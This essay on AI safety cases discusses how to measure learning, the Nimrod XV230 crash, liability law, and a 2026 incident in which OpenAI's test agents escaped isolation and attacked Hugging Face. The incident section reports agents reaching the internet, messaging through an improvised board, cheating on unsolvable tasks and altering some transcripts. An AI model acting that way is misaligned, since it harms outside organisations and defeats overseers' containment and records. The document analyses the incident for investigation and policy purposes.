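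Advocates reply that none of these problems will improve with waiting. A company with a poor safety culture will still have one in three years, and its first safety cases will then concern more dangerous models. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, makes the same point about legislation, arguing that waiting too long is now a greater risk than an imperfect first step. This is a good reply to critics who want to postpone safety cases until the method is ready, but it does not answer those who think that the same experts should be improving safeguards instead of writing arguments, or that governments should simply test the models themselves.

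### Signs that anyone is learning

If the point of an early safety case is to learn, advocates should be able to say what learning would look like. Karnofsky suggests that critics should focus less on the lack of rigour in early practices and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies list and eventually resolve their open questions.

The number of revisions is a poor measure on its own, because a company that loosened its standards every six months would score well. Anthropic has revised its policy several times, and one revision dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. The list of open questions is more informative, provided someone checks whether Juniper's developer answered the questions it removed or just stopped asking them.

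A regulator could test its reviewers by planting serious flaws in old safety cases and counting how many they find. Suppose they find 16 of 40 in the first year and 28 of 40 in the second, using different flaws of similar difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for this rise from 40% to 70% runs from about 9 to 51 percentage points, so the improvement would probably not be luck. With only ten flaws each year, the same percentages would be very weak evidence of improvement. The test is cheap, and it doesn't rely on real catastrophes, which are too rare for regulators to learn much from.

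Forecasts offer another check. Juniper's safety case predicted that the chatbot would not gain dangerous abilities within twelve months. After a year, the developer can find out whether it did. If 20 safety cases each made a forecast with 90% confidence, about 18 of the forecasts should hold. If only 12 do, the companies were overconfident, and the regulator should ask for larger safety margins in the next round.

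It is harder to tell whether safety cases affect decisions. If a regulator never sends one back, it may be reviewing them carelessly, or the companies may be preparing them well. OpenAI could help by publishing how many dissent reports led it to change or stop a training run, with an example or two. If none had done so after a year, the company would have to explain why no report had warranted a change.

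## Safety cases as a record for incident investigation and liability

A safety case is also a record of what a developer believed before it made a decision, which is useful if the decision turns out badly. In guidance for its own projects, the UK Ministry of Defence gives two reasons to keep such a record: written evidence carries more weight than spoken testimony under common law, and written reasons remain available after the staff who wrote them have left. People who have to sign an argument may also take more care over it.

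Suppose a criminal gang uses Juniper, the invented chatbot, to shut down a hospital's computers. Investigators could use Juniper's safety case in three ways:

- To find the false claim. If the developer had claimed that Juniper could not plan an intrusion, investigators could ask whether the test results were wrong or the conclusion drawn from them was.
- To judge whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew, by comparing the date of each warning with the date of release.
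- To identify who approved the release, and whether that person knew about the warnings.

A false claim in a safety case does not prove carelessness, because a user may have found a technique that no competent tester would have foreseen. The person who signed the safety case may also not be the person who ignored a warning.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Investigators concluded that fuel had ignited on a hot air duct. The manufacturer had fitted the duct in about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 increased the danger.

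The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

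Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, follows the fire risk from the duct through the safety case:

1. BAE's staff listed the risk as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, H73 was still "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. It deliberately did not disclose this, and gave the impression that it had finished the task.
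3. The project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed it off without having read any of them.
4. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

A Board of Inquiry had already established the probable physical causes of the Nimrod crash, even though enemy activity had cut short work at the site and most of the wreckage had since disappeared. The safety case also showed when people could have acted, and that they had rated the fatal hazard wrongly. According to a news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the project team's leader told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion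 in that part of the aircraft "improbable", and admitted that the grade should have been higher.

The dates also helped Haddon-Cave judge what people should have known. In November 2004 a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and he thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still four months from completion, so there was time to reconsider H73.

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people: three from BAE, three from the project team, two from QinetiQ and two successive chiefs of defence logistics. A company involved later accepted "full responsibility" for failings in its safety work, in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

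### What signatures could not show

The safety case was only part of Haddon-Cave's evidence. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that he studied many thousands of documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. The signatures alone would have suggested that an independent adviser had checked BAE's work.

An investigator who relied on the signatures would also have paid less attention to the two chiefs of defence logistics. Haddon-Cave criticised them for overseeing cuts and reorganisation that distracted people from safety, not for anything they did to the document. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision, so the investigator might have blamed someone with little power to change the outcome.

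The Nimrod accident supports the claim that a safety case makes blame easier to trace, but it is poor evidence that traceable blame prevents accidents. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Fear of blame is weakest when people are most complacent, because they do not expect an accident.

The document may have made things worse. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by giving people a false sense of security. None of the engineers or operators at the Nimrod's base had helped write the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed.

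He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The ministry kept safety cases but, according to Feakins and colleagues, rejected risk cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for aircraft, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

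### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Agents running on two models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI did not introduce safety cases until that autumn, but a technical report it published in August describes the controls in enough detail to reconstruct the main claims that a safety case for the tests would have needed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, provide further evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

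| Claim the tests relied on | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet except by approved routes | Agents did so in May and again in July | Failed |
| Agents in separate runs cannot communicate | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | Failed |
| Agents will keep to the tasks they are given | Many looked for ways to cheat, and about 700 joined the attack | Failed |
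| Staff will recognise a serious warning and stop the tests | In June, on-call staff advised that stopping was unnecessary | Failed |
| The repairs made in early July restored the isolation | Agents reached the internet within about a day of the tests resuming | Failed |
| Monitoring will catch an attack on outsiders in time | OpenAI discovered its agents' role a week after the attack | Failed |
| The logs are a reliable record | Agents altered parts of some transcripts | Uncertain |
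| Customers' data and OpenAI's products are out of reach | OpenAI reports no effect on either | Held, on OpenAI's account |

Several of these failures involved a shared service that supplied the agents with software, and that agents used to exchange messages and get onto the internet. A diagram of the argument would have shown that the claims about internet access and communication both depended on this service. OpenAI has since concluded that its controls must be independent of one another.

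The claim that agents keep to their tasks probably failed partly because of the tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A reviewer could have asked what a very persistent model would do with a task it could not complete.

The claim about logs is uncertain because the two reports are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, in some places and on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be about different records, but an investigator would need to know which records to trust.

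Wijk and colleagues reconstructed much of the attack from messages and about 1,300 transcripts, without a safety case. Feakins and colleagues cite a critic, apparently Wijk's colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases. The investigation partly supports this view, because good logs are a better guide to what agents did than any argument written beforehand. But logs cannot show what OpenAI was relying on when it let the tests resume.

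### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI had several warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed some and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own report gives the dates:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the tests but let them continue.
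- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline and made repairs.
- **7 July:** The tests resumed.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was. A safety case might have helped to connect the warnings. If the team had recorded its May observation as a defeater for the claim about internet access, that claim would have counted as unsupported when the June alert came. This might not have been enough, since H73 was also on the list for the Nimrod and the people who signed did not act on it.

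OpenAI's report does not name anyone who approved the decision to resume. It plans to clarify who can decide to pause or restart activity after such an incident, which suggests that this was unclear in July. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the chair of a project's safety committee has a letter setting out their delegated responsibility. The committee cannot make safety decisions unless certain people are present, including whoever wrote the safety case report.

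### From event to disclosure

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found evidence linking them to the break-in. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore went public one day after making the connection on 20 July, ten days after the break-in began on 11 July, and 56 days after the observation on 26 May. A 48-hour reporting deadline would be easy to meet if it ran from 20 July and impossible if it ran from 11 July. The law could hardly require a company to report something it doesn't know about, but a deadline that starts only when senior staff understand an event gives them little reason to find out quickly.

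A safety case could make the starting point clearer by listing events that would make a claim false, much as developers already choose indicators to monitor after release. If the list included any unauthorised access to the internet, the clock would start when an employee noticed such access, even if nobody yet knew how serious it was.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows another limit of voluntary disclosure. They spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's response and planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They write that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

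The investigators could therefore say a lot about what the agents did, but they did not assess whether OpenAI had responded reasonably. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations, which could take weeks or months, to also check whether a developer's planned measures would address the causes. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants companies to give investigators the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has, with legislation if necessary. Investigators with this access could start from the claims in a safety case instead of a list of questions agreed with the company.

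### Negligence

In Britain and the United States, someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them damage. A safety case is most relevant to whether the developer took reasonable care.

American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose the developer estimated in Juniper's safety case that the yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack was 1 in 1,000, and a monitoring system costing $200,000 a year would have halved it. The system would have prevented $250,000 of expected damage a year, so on this test the developer should have bought it. If the estimate had been 1 in 10,000,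 the system would have prevented only $25,000 a year, and the decision not to buy it would look reasonable.

A developer's own risk estimate could become evidence against it. The estimate could also help an honest company show that it had considered the system and had good reasons for thinking the risk was low. Such evidence matters even more in British prosecutions under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, where the defendant must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

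If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, each side could find support in the technical report. OpenAI could say that it had repaired the known flaws, that the agents then used a separate one nobody had known about, and that this was the first known attack of its kind. Hugging Face could reply that agents had repeatedly defeated the isolation in the six weeks before the tests resumed, so another failure was foreseeable even if its exact route was not. That reply seems stronger to me than a complaint about any single flaw, but a court would need to know what the people who restarted the tests had been told.

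OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face might want to use this to show that OpenAI should have installed this monitoring earlier. But American federal courts do not allow later improvements as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. That rule would not exclude a safety case written before the tests.

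### Misleading safety statements

A law against misleading statements can apply even when nobody has suffered harm. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

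A developer that writes a safety case makes more statements that could be wrong. If Juniper's developer wrote that the chatbot refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests when its tests showed 97%, it could face legal consequences even if no attacker had ever used the chatbot. If the tests did show 99.5% and users later found a new jailbreak, the dated results would help the developer show that the statement was reasonable when made.

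An accurate document can still mislead. BAE left hazard H73 open, but its staff gave the customer the impression that the task was complete. This is another reason to list unresolved hazards on the first page.

Haddon-Cave agreed with two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that the top claim of a safety case should be that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. The narrower claim is easier to defend, provided the developer also lists the risks it has not controlled.

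### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against claims for injury and property damage. A state can set up certification bodies without that protection, so the case for outside review does not depend on it.

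Supporters of a safe harbour can argue that it rewards developers for accepting scrutiny and makes their legal position more predictable. But approval may mean very little. An independent adviser signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, and a regulator may know much less about Juniper than its developer. Full immunity would leave the hospital in the earlier example with no claim against the developer, even if the developer had hidden a failed test from the reviewer.

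A weaker version would have courts presume that a company with an approved safety case took reasonable care, but let victims rebut the presumption with evidence. The presumption could exclude any risk that the company knew about but left out of its safety case. This would reward companies for disclosing risks, but they might respond by listing every danger they could think of. The law would therefore have to require an argument about how the company controls each risk.

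Approval of a safety case need not protect an operator from liability. Britain's nuclear operators need a regulator to accept their safety cases, but under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 they can still have to compensate victims of a nuclear accident even if they were not at fault. Regulators can use safety cases to decide whether an activity may go ahead, while a separate law determines who pays for the damage.

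### Whether fear of lawsuits would spoil the document

The main objection to using safety cases as evidence in court is that their authors would write vaguer claims, which are harder to disprove. A cautious lawyer would prefer "The company maintains robust monitoring" to "The monitor detects 90% of intrusions within an hour", which tests can disprove, even though the vaguer claim gives a reviewer almost nothing to check.

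Developers might also leave doubts out altogether, because an entry like H73 shows that the company knew about a hazard. A company that never wrote the hazard down can more easily claim ignorance. Developers might also try to keep the document secret by having lawyers commission it. This might not work, since American courts generally do not protect documents that a company would have produced anyway in the ordinary course of business. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach for roughly that reason, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged the work.

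One option is to let developers submit candid safety cases to a regulator under legal protection. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though courts can still hear the facts that its investigators gathered. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' opinions and doubts but not test results, dates or the names of those who approved a decision. The regulator could still act on an engineer's ignored warning, but victims would be unable to use it in court, where it may be the best evidence that a company was careless.

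Another reply is to punish omissions, but the penalties would have to be large. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 in 100, and recording a known weakness would add $100 million to the damages Juniper's developer would pay after one. Recording the weakness then has an expected cost of $1 million. If investigators discover omissions only after accidents, and then only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make hiding the weakness more expensive than recording it. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too small on these figures. If auditors caught one omission in ten before any accident, a penalty of about $10 million would be enough.

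Denying developers immunity from liability when their safety cases are approved also helps, because they then gain less from a vague document that satisfies the reviewer. Honest admissions remain just as risky, so this works best with some protection for candid submissions.

A regulator should also require the engineers who ran the tests to write and sign the claims that depend on those tests. Lawyers could check the wording, but they should not write the argument. Haddon-Cave recalls a railway inspector telling Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". A lawyer who has never worked with the model would be no better able than those consultants to notice what the argument leaves out.
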